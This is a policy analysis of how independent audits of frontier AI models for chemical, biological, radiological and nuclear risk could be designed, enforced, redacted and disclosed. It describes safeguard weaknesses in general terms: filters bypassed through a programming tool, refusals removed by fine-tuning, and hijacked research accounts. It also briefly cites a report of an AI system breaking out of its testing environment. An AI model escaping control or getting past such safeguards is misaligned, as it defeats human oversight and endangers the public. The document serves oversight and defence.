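Most of the available tests also cover only biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* mentions plans to add chemical, radiological and nuclear questions, as well as languages other than English. The European Commission may help to fill the gap. It has hired a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI to monitor how AI expands access to CBRN threats. The consortium includes GovAI and SecureBio, which will spend three years adapting its biological tests for the Commission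 and building new ones. Because SecureBio also tests models for developers, the Commission should have someone else check that the tests don't favour methods SecureBio already uses.

Trusted access programmes are the hardest part to standardise, because whether a model should answer a question depends on who is asking. BioTIER scores models against a policy for the general public. A model for verified researchers should answer many of the 149 questions that the public version should refuse, so auditors need a second answer key to score it. A single key for all researchers may still be too simple, since a scientist who works on plant diseases has no obvious need for help with human viruses.

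GovAI recommends extra oversight wherever a programme relaxes the model's own restrictions. An auditor would therefore test how the developer approves people and monitors them afterwards. The auditor could submit invented applications and check whether the developer detects approved accounts being used for work outside their stated project. If the developer rejected all of 30 invented applicants, the auditor could conclude only that it would wrongly approve fewer than about 10% of similar ones, assuming the applications were independent. That is a weak guarantee for a programme that gives people a less restricted model. A real attacker might also avoid the application process by taking over the account of a rightly approved scientist.

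## How audit findings could decide a release

An auditor's grade of "not supported" for a safeguard claim doesn't by itself block a release, so legislators have to decide what follows from it. They could require the developer only to report that an audit took place, require it to answer the findings before release, let a public body delay the release, or forbid release without a passing certificate.

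In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to launch a model on 1 June. On 18 May, its auditor finds that a novice can get sustained help with a known pathogen through the model's programming tool, because the biological filter doesn't check everything that passes through the tool. The chat version blocks the same requests. Engineers need five weeks to repair the filter, until 22 June, and the auditor needs another week to retest it. A rival releases a similar model on 8 June.

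### The developer only reports the audit

Under this rule, the developer can launch both products on 1 June, a week before its rival, and leave the fault unfixed for three weeks. The developer's public report names the auditor but describes the result only in general terms, because an exact description would help attackers.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require developers to publish the results of their risk assessments, and how much they used third parties, no later than a model's release. State laws already work this way at launch.

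If audit findings are only advisory, a developer can release a model despite a fault the auditor has reported. If someone then uses the model to make a weapon, the developer alone carries the blame, since the auditor warned it. This rule costs little, and an auditor's mistake can't delay a sound model. But the developer weighs only its own losses. Suppose a four-week delay would cost it $100 million and an attack would cause $10 billion of damage. Waiting is worthwhile for the public if the unfixed fault adds more than a 1% chance of an attack. A developer that expects to pay at most $1 billion in damages would wait only if the added chance were above 10%. The public's true threshold is probably below 1%, because some of the developer's lost sales would go to rivals, so the delay would cost the public less than $100 million.

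### The developer must answer the findings first

The FRONTIER Act's timetable could serve for this rule. The largest developers would have 14 days after receiving an assessment to describe in writing what they had done or would do about it. The auditor would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. The bill ties these deadlines to reports that auditors file at least every six months, not to releases. If a law required both steps before release, the developer in the invented case could reply by 1 June and might not have the auditor's opinion until 8 June.

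The developer could offer to launch the chat version and hold back the programming tool until the repair passes. The auditor would probably call that adequate, and the chat version would launch on the same day as the rival's model. The developer could instead promise to watch accounts more closely, receive an opinion of "inadequate" and launch everything anyway.

The developer is still to blame, and it has now signed a document showing that it knew about the fault. Few executives would want to explain such a document after an attack. The rule fails when a company under pressure writes a convincing plan and then misses its own deadlines, so the auditor should have to check each promised repair.

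### A public body can delay the release

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, followed by a renewable final order of 90 days. Anyone who broke an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if they did so wilfully.

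In the invented case, the auditor would refer the fault by 21 May. A provisional order served on 27 May could last until 11 July, long enough for the repair and the retest. The order could apply to the programming tool alone, because the bill allows orders limited to particular uses or channels.

The Secretary now shares the blame for mistakes, but more for allowing a dangerous model than for delaying a safe one. An attack using a model the Secretary had allowed would be widely reported, while a medical discovery that came a month late would go unnoticed. That could make officials too cautious, although pressure from the White House could push them the other way. The bill requires a hearing if the developer requests one in time, but courts could not review a provisional order before a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A mistaken order could therefore delay a developer by six weeks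 with no appeal outside the department. In return, no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

A public body can consider things that an auditor can't, such as intelligence about a terrorist group or evidence that a rival's model already gives the same help. But leaving the decision to a public body works badly if developers don't know the standard they have to meet. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials might also disagree about whether the bill's term "imminent", defined as "present or impending", describes a fault that no known attacker is using.

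### No release without a passing certificate

Here the programming tool can't launch before 29 June, and the chat version has to wait too unless the certificate can cover one product at a time. If the auditor has started another job by then, the wait will be longer. The rival would also have needed a certificate to launch on 8 June, so the developer doesn't lose customers to a company that skipped the audit, unless that company is beyond the law's reach.

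Vietnam requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to undergo conformity assessments, audits and independent testing before deployment and again after significant changes, according to the law firm Cooley.

When a certified model causes harm, much of the blame moves to the auditor, because the developer can point to the certificate. How much an auditor should pay for a mistake is hard to settle. A testing firm with an income of $5 million could never compensate the victims of an attack that caused $10 billion in damage, so unlimited liability would mostly drive firms away. The FRONTIER Act would make licensed auditors immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved that their wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. An auditor could instead lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be poorly protected, unless it had identified the problem and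 the developer had ignored its advice.

If release requires an auditor's certificate, developers cannot overrule the auditor, even when the auditor is wrong. Suppose developers release 24 models in a year, four of them with a serious fault, and auditors catch 80% of the faulty models but wrongly fail 10% of the sound ones. The auditors would block about three faulty models and two sound ones, and certify about one faulty model. If developers only had to respond to the findings, they could release the two sound models anyway, but they could also release the three faulty ones.

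| Rule | Launch in the invented case | Who carries the blame | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the audit | 1 June, with the fault open | Developer | Cheap; no needless delay | Developer launches when its own losses are small |
| Answer the findings | As late as 8 June, with or without the programming tool | Developer, with proof that it knew | Creates a record; allows compromise | Promises replace repairs |
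| Public body may delay | Chat on 1 June; tool after the retest | Developer and officials | Can weigh secret evidence and rivals' models | Politics, excess caution, unclear standards |
| Passing certificate | 29 June or later | Largely the auditor | No certificate, no exposure to the public | Queues, lenient passes, binding mistakes |

Legislators can combine these rules. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, it would probably be enough to require the developer to respond to the findings and to let a public authority delay the release, because the developer can still withdraw the model afterwards. There are few qualified testers and no agreed pass mark, so requiring a certificate for every model now would lead to long waits or lax audits. A certificate makes more sense for models that reach the developers' upper thresholds and for releases that nobody can reverse.

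### What should trigger a fresh audit

Whichever rule applies, a developer could avoid it by changing the model after the audit. The FRONTIER Act would let the government order a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The bill's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), releasing its weights and adding a feature. New training alone should also count, but it's unclear whether it would, because the definition concerns changes in how the developer deploys a model. The bill leaves the detailed criteria to regulations.

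| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What the auditor should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New training | The model may have new abilities or weaker refusals | All capability and safeguard tests |
| New tools | The model may carry out steps that it could only describe before | Tasks that use the tool, and the filters around it |
| Wider access | More people look for weaknesses, and vetting no longer keeps them out | Safeguard tests, and checks on whether monitoring staff can cope |
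| Fine-tuning by customers | Customers may remove refusals, even by accident | Tests on copies with further training |
| Release of the weights | Filters, monitoring and account bans no longer protect the model | Capability tests without safeguards, including on copies with further training |

An updated model should be compared with the last version an auditor examined, not with the previous update, because small changes can add up. Suppose a law requires a new audit whenever a model's score on a virology test rises by five points. If each update were compared only with the one before it, a developer could release three updates that each add three points, raising the score by nine without triggering an audit.

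A model can also become more dangerous without changing if someone publishes a way past its safeguards. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that concluded its earlier favourable finding no longer held would have seven days to file a new report. The developer would then have a week to respond, half the usual time.

### Releasing the weights

CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from a European think tank, describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". An emergency order could make the developer take down its own copy but would do little about copies on thousands of private computers.

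Publishing the weights also changes what the auditor has to test. The faulty filter in the invented case would hardly matter for an open model, because someone misusing the model would run it without any filter. The auditor should test how much help the model gives after a skilled team has spent some time and money removing its protections, and compare that with the help existing open models already provide, since only the difference is new.

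CFG proposes tiers in which a developer may open a model further as it demonstrates more safety. For example, the developer could offer the model only through its own servers for six months before publishing the weights. Outsiders would then find abilities that the auditor had missed while the developer could still withdraw the model. Researchers who want to study or adapt the weights would have to wait six months, though vetted laboratories could get the weights earlier under contract.

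OpenAI said in 2025 that it would test its planned open model against its own risk framework, and it later postponed the release, citing safety concerns. CFG considers this a possible precedent but points out that the effort was voluntary and had no outside oversight.

### Should use inside the company count as deployment?

By 18 May, several thousand employees of the hypothetical developer might already have been using the model for weeks. The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, so staff use wouldn't count as deployment. But the bill would extend the largest developers' assessments to catastrophic risks from internal use, and its emergency orders could restrict such use. Cooley notes that the Illinois law also covers "significant internal use". That law requires developers to review their risk assessments before such use begins and to send summaries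 of the risks to a state agency, usually every three months.

Harm can begin before a model is released. Representative Erin Houchin referred to an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That was a failure of control, which is different from the risk that someone uses an unreleased model to help make a weapon. A company has fewer employees than customers, knows who its employees are, and can log what they do. But some employees use versions of the model that don't refuse requests, and a thief could take a model that the company has never released.

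Treating all internal use as deployment would be circular, because developers and auditors have to use a model to test it. A better trigger is when the company opens the model to staff outside the teams that build and test it. Before then, an auditor could check who has access, whether the filters are on for everyone who doesn't need them off, and how well the company protects the weights. Requiring a full certificate at that stage would delay work for little gain in CBRN safety.

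### What an audit does in court

Suppose an attacker uses the model to injure people in California, and the victims sue the developer. Under SB 813, the court can treat an audit that followed a standard identified by the state as relevant, but the audit alone doesn't win the case for the developer. Ignoring the standard doesn't by itself make the developer liable either. The clause will matter little until the state has identified its standards.

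GovBuddy's copy refers to "the fact that an audit has been performed", not to a favourable result, so the same audit could help either side. It is evidence of care if the developer repaired the filter before launch. If the developer launched on 1 June without the repair, the victims can use the audit to show that the developer had known about the fault for two weeks.

Letting an audit settle whether a developer is liable would be a mistake, because the developer could then escape liability for harm caused through a product the auditor never tested. Companies would push harder for this under a certificate rule, because they would want legal protection in return for waiting for approval. The FRONTIER Act gives immunity only to auditors, so victims could still sue the developer.

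The law firm Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises them to review how the audits are covered by legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. A cautious company might narrow the audit or ask the auditor to report bad findings by phone instead of in writing. Legislators could counter this by requiring auditors to put every serious finding in writing and by ruling out privilege for legally required audits.

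### Delay and false assurance

President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI on 21 May 2026, saying he didn't want to "get in the way of" America's lead in AI (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). Some industry officials had wanted to limit the government's early access to 14 days, instead of the 30 in the order he eventually signed, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). That access is for voluntary cyber tests, but the same worry about delay applies to biology, where delaying a model could delay vaccine research.

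Testing need not delay a launch much if it starts early. SecureBio, for example, finished its 18-day test of GPT-6.2 Astra four days before the release. The longer delays come from repairing faults, which makes the model safer, and from waiting for auditors, which does not, so the law should set deadlines for auditors. Vetted biologists could use the model under supervision while engineers repair the public version. This would protect much of the useful science, though not the work of researchers whom no developer has vetted.

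The risk of false assurance is harder to answer. People might trust a certified model more than an uncertified one even if the auditor had tested it badly. According to MLex (2026), David London of the software industry group BSA objected to California's laws because AI standards are still developing. London's main concern was fragmentation, but immature standards also make a passing certificate less meaningful. Narrow audit opinions that expire would help, as would re-checks by a second team. For the next few years, though, a published list of repaired and unrepaired faults would probably be less misleading than a pass.

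### Large firms and small ones

The fixed costs of audits weigh more on small companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says the bill covers only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. Its ongoing assessments would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The yearly compliance audit would apply from $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. If an audit costs $1 million, three of them would hardly be a barrier for a company at the lower threshold, because they would add 0.3% to its spending.

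These thresholds measure money, but a small company could build a model that is just as useful to a weapon-maker. A rule based on the model's tested ability would cover that company, though the audit costs might bankrupt it. A fund that large developers pay into could cover audits for small ones. The body that runs the fund should also schedule the audits, or the biggest companies could book the few qualified biologists for the whole year.

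### State rules and federal opposition

OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote in a company blog post, quoted by MLex, that OpenAI would prefer federal requirements but that California could help set the rules in the meantime. BSA's London wants California to build on national and international standards instead of creating a separate regime. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, supports the FRONTIER Act partly as an alternative to what he calls a "fifty-state patchwork".

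The Justice Department has also opposed state rules in court, intervening in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning six months earlier. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum expects more states to follow California and calls 2027 "the year of the AI audit".

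Conflicting rules would waste scarce testers' time, but states can avoid much of the duplication by accepting each other's audits. SB 813 already directs California's agency to accept a report written for a similar requirement where practicable. It's harder to justify a federal law that removes state rules without replacing them. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from making certification or other approval a condition of release, but doesn't impose such a condition itself. If Congress passed it unchanged, states could no longer adopt the proposed requirement, and the federal government would need another law to do so.

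Bullock (2026), writing for the Institute for Law & AI in *Congress Should Do Something*, made a similar complaint about the Great American AI Act, the broader proposal from which the bill developed. Bullock considered the Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but harmful overall as written because it overrode so many state laws. A fair compromise would let federal law replace a state's audit rule only where the federal rule is at least as strict.

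Congress may not settle the matter soon. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

### Developers and open models beyond the law's reach

A release requirement in one country doesn't stop a developer in another from publishing its weights. CFG gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as potentially carrying a high CBRN risk and kept its weights private, while the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure whether DeepSeek's model was equally useful for weapons, and nobody outside the company could require it to test for that.

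A country can still refuse to let companies sell or host an unaudited model on its territory. This would stop most ordinary businesses from using the model, but not someone who downloads it in secret. The audit requirement would therefore mainly delay misuse rather than prevent it permanently. CFG cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by about five to 22 months, and Epoch expected that gap to shrink. Governments would have to use that time to set up defences that work whichever model an attacker has, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

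If the rival in the invented case were a foreign company that published an equally helpful open model on 8 June, holding back the first developer's programming tool until 29 June would protect almost nobody. A public body could lift its order once testers had confirmed that the rival's model gave the same help, whereas a strict certificate rule would still keep the tool off the market. Officials should insist on that confirmation, because developers facing a delay will claim that another model is just as dangerous.

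## What to publish and what to withhold

A regulator that delays or approves a model has to justify the decision to people who can't see most of the evidence. If the whole audit stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether it was done carefully, and independent scientists can't point out badly designed tests. But a complete CBRN audit contains working answers to dangerous questions and a list of ways past the safeguards. Publishing it would create an *information hazard*, a risk of harm from making true information public.

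Companies also keep secrets for business reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety evidence could help malicious actors, while other parts, such as details of computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. Trade secrets can safely go to any official bound to keep them confidential, but only a few vetted people should see a dangerous answer. An audit report should therefore give the reason for each deletion.

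### Sorting the findings by hazard

Most of what the public needs to know would be of little use to an attacker.

| Part of the report | What an attacker could learn from it | Who could safely see it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which weapon domains nobody tested | Everyone, by domain; only the regulator for the subjects within each domain |
| Methods | Which approaches the testers tried | Everyone in outline; only cleared readers for exact techniques |
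| Testers | Whom to bribe, threaten or recruit | Everyone for the firm and its qualifications; only the regulator for people's names |
| Overall result | Whether the safeguards are strong or weak | Everyone |
| Test questions | Which details experts consider important for a weapon | Cleared readers; everyone for one censored example |
| Model answers | Part of a weapons method | Cleared specialists who have to grade them |
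| Unrepaired faults | A way past the safeguards | The developer's repair staff and the regulator's cleared staff; everyone for the number of faults |

Publishing the scope of testing carries a risk, because "nuclear: not tested" shows attackers where nobody has looked. Hiding the gap would be worse, because customers and legislators would assume that someone had tested for nuclear risk, and nobody would press for the missing test. Announcing that a serious fault exists tells attackers little, because AISI's results already suggest that every system has one.

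The test questions should stay hidden from the developer too, so the auditor would have to send them straight to the regulator instead of giving the client everything to pass on, as auditors usually do.

### One finding in three layers

An audit report could have three layers: a summary for the public, a full report for the regulator, and a restricted annex for a few cleared readers. This arrangement might still leak sensitive information.

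Suppose a developer promises that its model will answer no more than 5% of requests for help repairing watches. The auditor sends 40 requests on each of ten subjects, and the model answers 20 of the 400, or exactly 5%. The average is within the promised limit, but 18 of the 20 answered requests concern pocket watches, because the developer trained its filter on text about wristwatches.

| Layer | What it contains about the fault | Readers |
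|---|---|---|
| Public summary | The safeguards exceeded the 5% limit in one of ten subjects, where 45% of requests got through. The developer has repaired the filter, and none of 100 new requests got through | Everyone |
| Full report | The subject was pocket watches, and the filter's training text covered only wristwatches. Results for all ten subjects, the engineers' explanation, the repair records and the testers' names | Regulator |
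| Restricted annex | The 40 requests, the 18 answers and the experts' grades, including six answers that would let a novice rebuild a pocket watch | Cleared specialists at the regulator, and any second team that re-checks the audit |

The summary gives the rate for the worst subject because the average would mislead people. A reader who saw only "5%, within the limit" would not know that the filter failed on almost half the requests about pocket watches.

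If the developer hadn't yet repaired the filter, small additions to the summary could reveal the fault. An attacker with a list of the ten subjects would need to try five or six on average to find the weak one, which might take an afternoon. Publishing results for only the other nine would be no safer, since anyone who knew about watches would notice that pocket watches were missing.

A regulator could test whether a draft summary is too detailed by giving it to one team and nothing to another, then having both look for the fault in a copy of the unrepaired model. If the team with the summary found it much faster, the summary would be too detailed. This is an uplift test with the summary in place of the model, and AI agents could repeat it many times at little cost. To check whether the summary is detailed enough, the regulator could ask specialists who had read only the summary to grade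 the safeguards. If their grades differed sharply from the auditor's, the summary would be missing something important.

The annex remains dangerous even if the summary is well written. Suppose each reader has a 0.5% chance a year of leaking it, whether on purpose or by losing a laptop. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 6% with 12 readers and 63% with 200. If the 12 readers kept access for eight years, the chance would reach 38%. Readers should therefore lose access as soon as they finish the job that required it.

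### STREAM and the reports developers already publish

Without an agreed list of contents, each developer can fill its public summary with whatever looks best. GovAI has called for standard reporting of safeguard tests, and STREAM already offers a checklist of 28 items in six groups for reporting tests of what a model can do. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

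| Group | Examples of what a developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Who might misuse the ability; which scores would raise or settle the concern; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading | Number of questions; how graders worked and whether they agreed |
| Drawing out the model's abilities | Exact model version; safeguards active during the test; techniques used |
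| Model's performance | Typical and best scores; number of runs; margin of uncertainty |
| Comparison | Which human experts took the test and how they scored |
| Interpretation | What would prove the conclusion wrong; time allowed for studying results before release; notable disagreements |

If an item is too hazardous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give the details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report. This resembles the restricted annex, except that the developer chooses who sees the details.

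STREAM measures how well a developer describes a test, not how good the test is, so a clear account of a useless benchmark could get full marks. The checklist also leaves out red teaming and trials with human participants. These provide the most important evidence for a CBRN audit, which would need further items to cover them.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM checklist. Some of its 28 items are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, and merging them leaves 23. For eight of the 23, at least one report satisfied the item fully. For another eight, the best report satisfied it only in part, and for the other seven, no report satisfied it at all.

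No single report came close to that combined score. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23 items at least in part, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

None of the reports met the other seven items, which included giving a sample question, fully describing how testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating which result would prove the conclusion wrong. Safety could justify some secrecy about the first two, although Reed and colleagues point out that a developer can censor the dangerous part of a sample question and still show readers what kind of test it is. Safety can't justify leaving out the third, because an attacker learns nothing from a company's standard of proof.

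Leaving out harmless details can mislead readers. OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor o1 on a virology test in which the model picks one right answer. SecureBio later ran a harder version in which the model has to find every right answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 knew no more virology than o1. OpenAI stated which format it used, but SecureBio had not yet published its recommended version, so readers could not tell how much the format mattered.

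The three people who wrote the study had also helped to write STREAM. The developers had published their reports before STREAM existed, so the low scores show what was missing from reports in 2025, not that companies had ignored an agreed standard. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra covers several of the items by giving question counts, indicative thresholds and the effect of refusals.

### What Illinois and California let companies redact

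Illinois law provides for a public and a secret version of the audit report but no intermediate version for regulators, so the officials who enforce the law may see no more than the public does. A developer must publish its redacted report and send a copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Latham & Watkins confirm that this copy is also redacted. Both offices can request access to the report, but the redactions still apply, according to the Illinois General Assembly's text of the law.

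The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. The auditor might not have a copy, because the Act lets the developer require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to copy or keep material. An auditor whose conclusion is challenged three years later might then have no notes to defend it.

Under the Act, a developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as the need for secrecy allows. But the Act doesn't assign anyone to compare the redacted and unredacted versions and decide whether a redaction was necessary.

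The next year's auditor might catch an unjustified redaction. The yearly audit covers compliance with the whole section of the Act that contains the redaction rule, so such a redaction would be a deviation worth reporting. But the finding would come a year late, and the developer could try to redact it too.

A small amendment could fix this by giving both offices the full audit report on request. The Act already exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the report would stay out of public view. That exemption also suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, perhaps in an investigation. The restricted annex would still need separate storage, since an ordinary state office has no reason to hold answers about pathogens.

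GovBuddy's copy of California's SB 813 contains a similar redaction clause for the yearly report that an independent verification organisation writes about its own methods, funding and governance. The organisation makes the redactions itself, and must describe and justify each one and keep the original for five years. SB 813 doesn't name anyone to check the redactions either. The clause doesn't cover audits of developers, and SB 813 doesn't require anyone to publish those audits.

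### Who decides what is sensitive

Anthropic's Dario Amodei conceded in a September 2026 essay that, although the company's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes the line as an admission that a long report may be incomplete. Amodei would let embedded evaluators publish their key findings "without editorial control". The company could redact sensitive material but not merely unfavourable findings. Critics reply that the company itself would decide what counts as sensitive, with its business in mind.

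The negotiations that followed gave the critics some support. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, October 2026). Another person told Reuters that the evidence needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

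Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over evaluators' reports until at least 5 October, according to Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reviews and approves reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and reviewers can disclose that it made large cuts.

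Anthropic's exception for new firms could matter a great deal for CBRN audits. If a law created a market for these audits, most of the auditors would be new, and the exception would let the audited company veto their first reports.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an established evaluator, had found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment concerned how much AI speeds up the company's research, not weapons. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that the company had made redactions, and identify where its findings depended on the redacted material. But readers had to take most of the reasoning behind those conclusions on trust.

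Anthropic described the redactions as removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Helping rivals would cost the company money, but it could also make AI more dangerous, so an outsider can't tell which concern mattered more. The same ambiguity would arise in a CBRN audit, because the design of a biological filter is a trade secret that would also help people get past the filter.

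A company can also mislead people without redacting anything. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's wording was defensible, since its estimate was below two and it thought that estimate more likely too high than too low. But people who read only the public version would have been more confident than the company that the true figure was below two.

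The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. For CBRN, similar wording could hide how close a model is to needing much stronger safeguards.

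Someone therefore has to compare the public and private versions, and METR has tried several ways to do this. METR (2026) received the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk and included a synopsis of the redactions in its review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions except where noted. A law could require every CBRN auditor to sign a similar statement at almost no cost.

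The statement wouldn't cover evidence that the developer left out from the start. In a review of an Anthropic report from February 2026, METR noted that the report contained no redactions but relied heavily on non-public evidence. METR did not assess whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A CBRN auditor should be asked to judge omissions as well as redactions.

The auditor could write the public summary and let the developer propose deletions, each marked "hazard" or "commercial". An official with security clearance would have five working days to decide any dispute. If the official missed the deadline, a disputed hazard would stay secret and a disputed trade secret would go into the summary. The defaults differ because nobody can withdraw a published weapons method, while a company can usually recover from losing a trade secret. Developers would be tempted to call everything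 a hazard, so the official should publish how many of each company's claims failed.

Giving the auditor complete freedom to publish would be a mistake. Stan mentions a contract seen by Reuters that lets review firms publish confidential details without the company's consent. That might suit an audit of how a company is run, but an auditor could also misjudge what would help an attacker. The official's veto over publishing hazardous details should therefore bind both the auditor and the company.

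These rights need to be set in law, because a company can narrow a voluntary promise. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September.

### When to disclose a fault

The Illinois Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting a "critical safety incident" covers a flaw in a biological filter only once it contributes to actual harm. The Act sets no deadline for telling the state about a known flaw that nobody has yet exploited. If the auditor found such a flaw in March and finished the report in November, officials might first read about it in December, in redacted form.

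Ideally, the auditor would tell both the developer and the regulator about a weakness within 72 hours of discovering it. The regulator would warn other developers if the same weakness might affect their models. The public summary would give the number of unfixed weaknesses at release, and a general description of each one after the developer fixes it.

Secrecy only buys time for the repair. Suppose outsiders would take 100 days on average to find a weakness for themselves, with the same chance every day. The chance that one of them finds it within *t* days is:

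P(found) = 1 − e^(−t/100)

The chance is about 30% if the repair takes five weeks and 59% if it takes 90 days. The regulator should therefore set a deadline for the repair and restrict the product if the developer misses it.

Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw and then publish the details, so the company has a strong reason to hurry. A CBRN auditor can't make the same threat, because publishing the details would endanger the public. The auditor could instead publish only that the developer had missed its deadline, which would embarrass the developer without helping an attacker.

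Some details should stay secret even after the developer fixes the flaw, because a method that no longer works on one model may still work on another company's model or on downloaded copies of an open model.

### Protecting auditors who disagree

The lead auditor's signature on an Illinois report can hide a serious dispute. Suppose a team has two biologists, and only one believes that a novice could use the model's answers. If the lead auditor accepts the milder view, the public would read "supported" without learning that one of the two people qualified to judge had disagreed.

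STREAM asks developers to report notable disagreements about what the results mean, and a CBRN audit should do the same. If one of an audit's two biologists dissented, the public summary would report that and identify the disputed claim. The dissenter would send the full argument directly to the regulator, so that neither the lead auditor nor the developer could soften it, and would put any dangerous details in the annex. Anonymity would offer the dissenter little protection, because everyone involved would know it was one of two people.

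The dissenter would also need legal protection. The Illinois Act protects a developer's "covered employees", who are responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a danger or a violation to the state. An outside auditor isn't the developer's employee, and the developer can impose confidentiality terms on the audit. Illinois's general whistleblower law may help in some cases. California's AB 1405 is stronger on this point because it expressly protects an auditor's staff.

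A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, may have a similar gap. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, consider the bill strong overall but warn that it could fail to protect evaluators contracted to test frontier models, or employees who report violations of state AI laws. Congress could protect these evaluators by extending the bill to contractors and their staff.

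Even then, a developer could quietly hire a different firm the next year, so assigning auditors at random would help more than a right to sue. Protection from retaliation should also depend on where the dissenter takes the evidence. It should cover a biologist who shows a model's dangerous answer to the regulator's cleared staff, but not one who posts it online.
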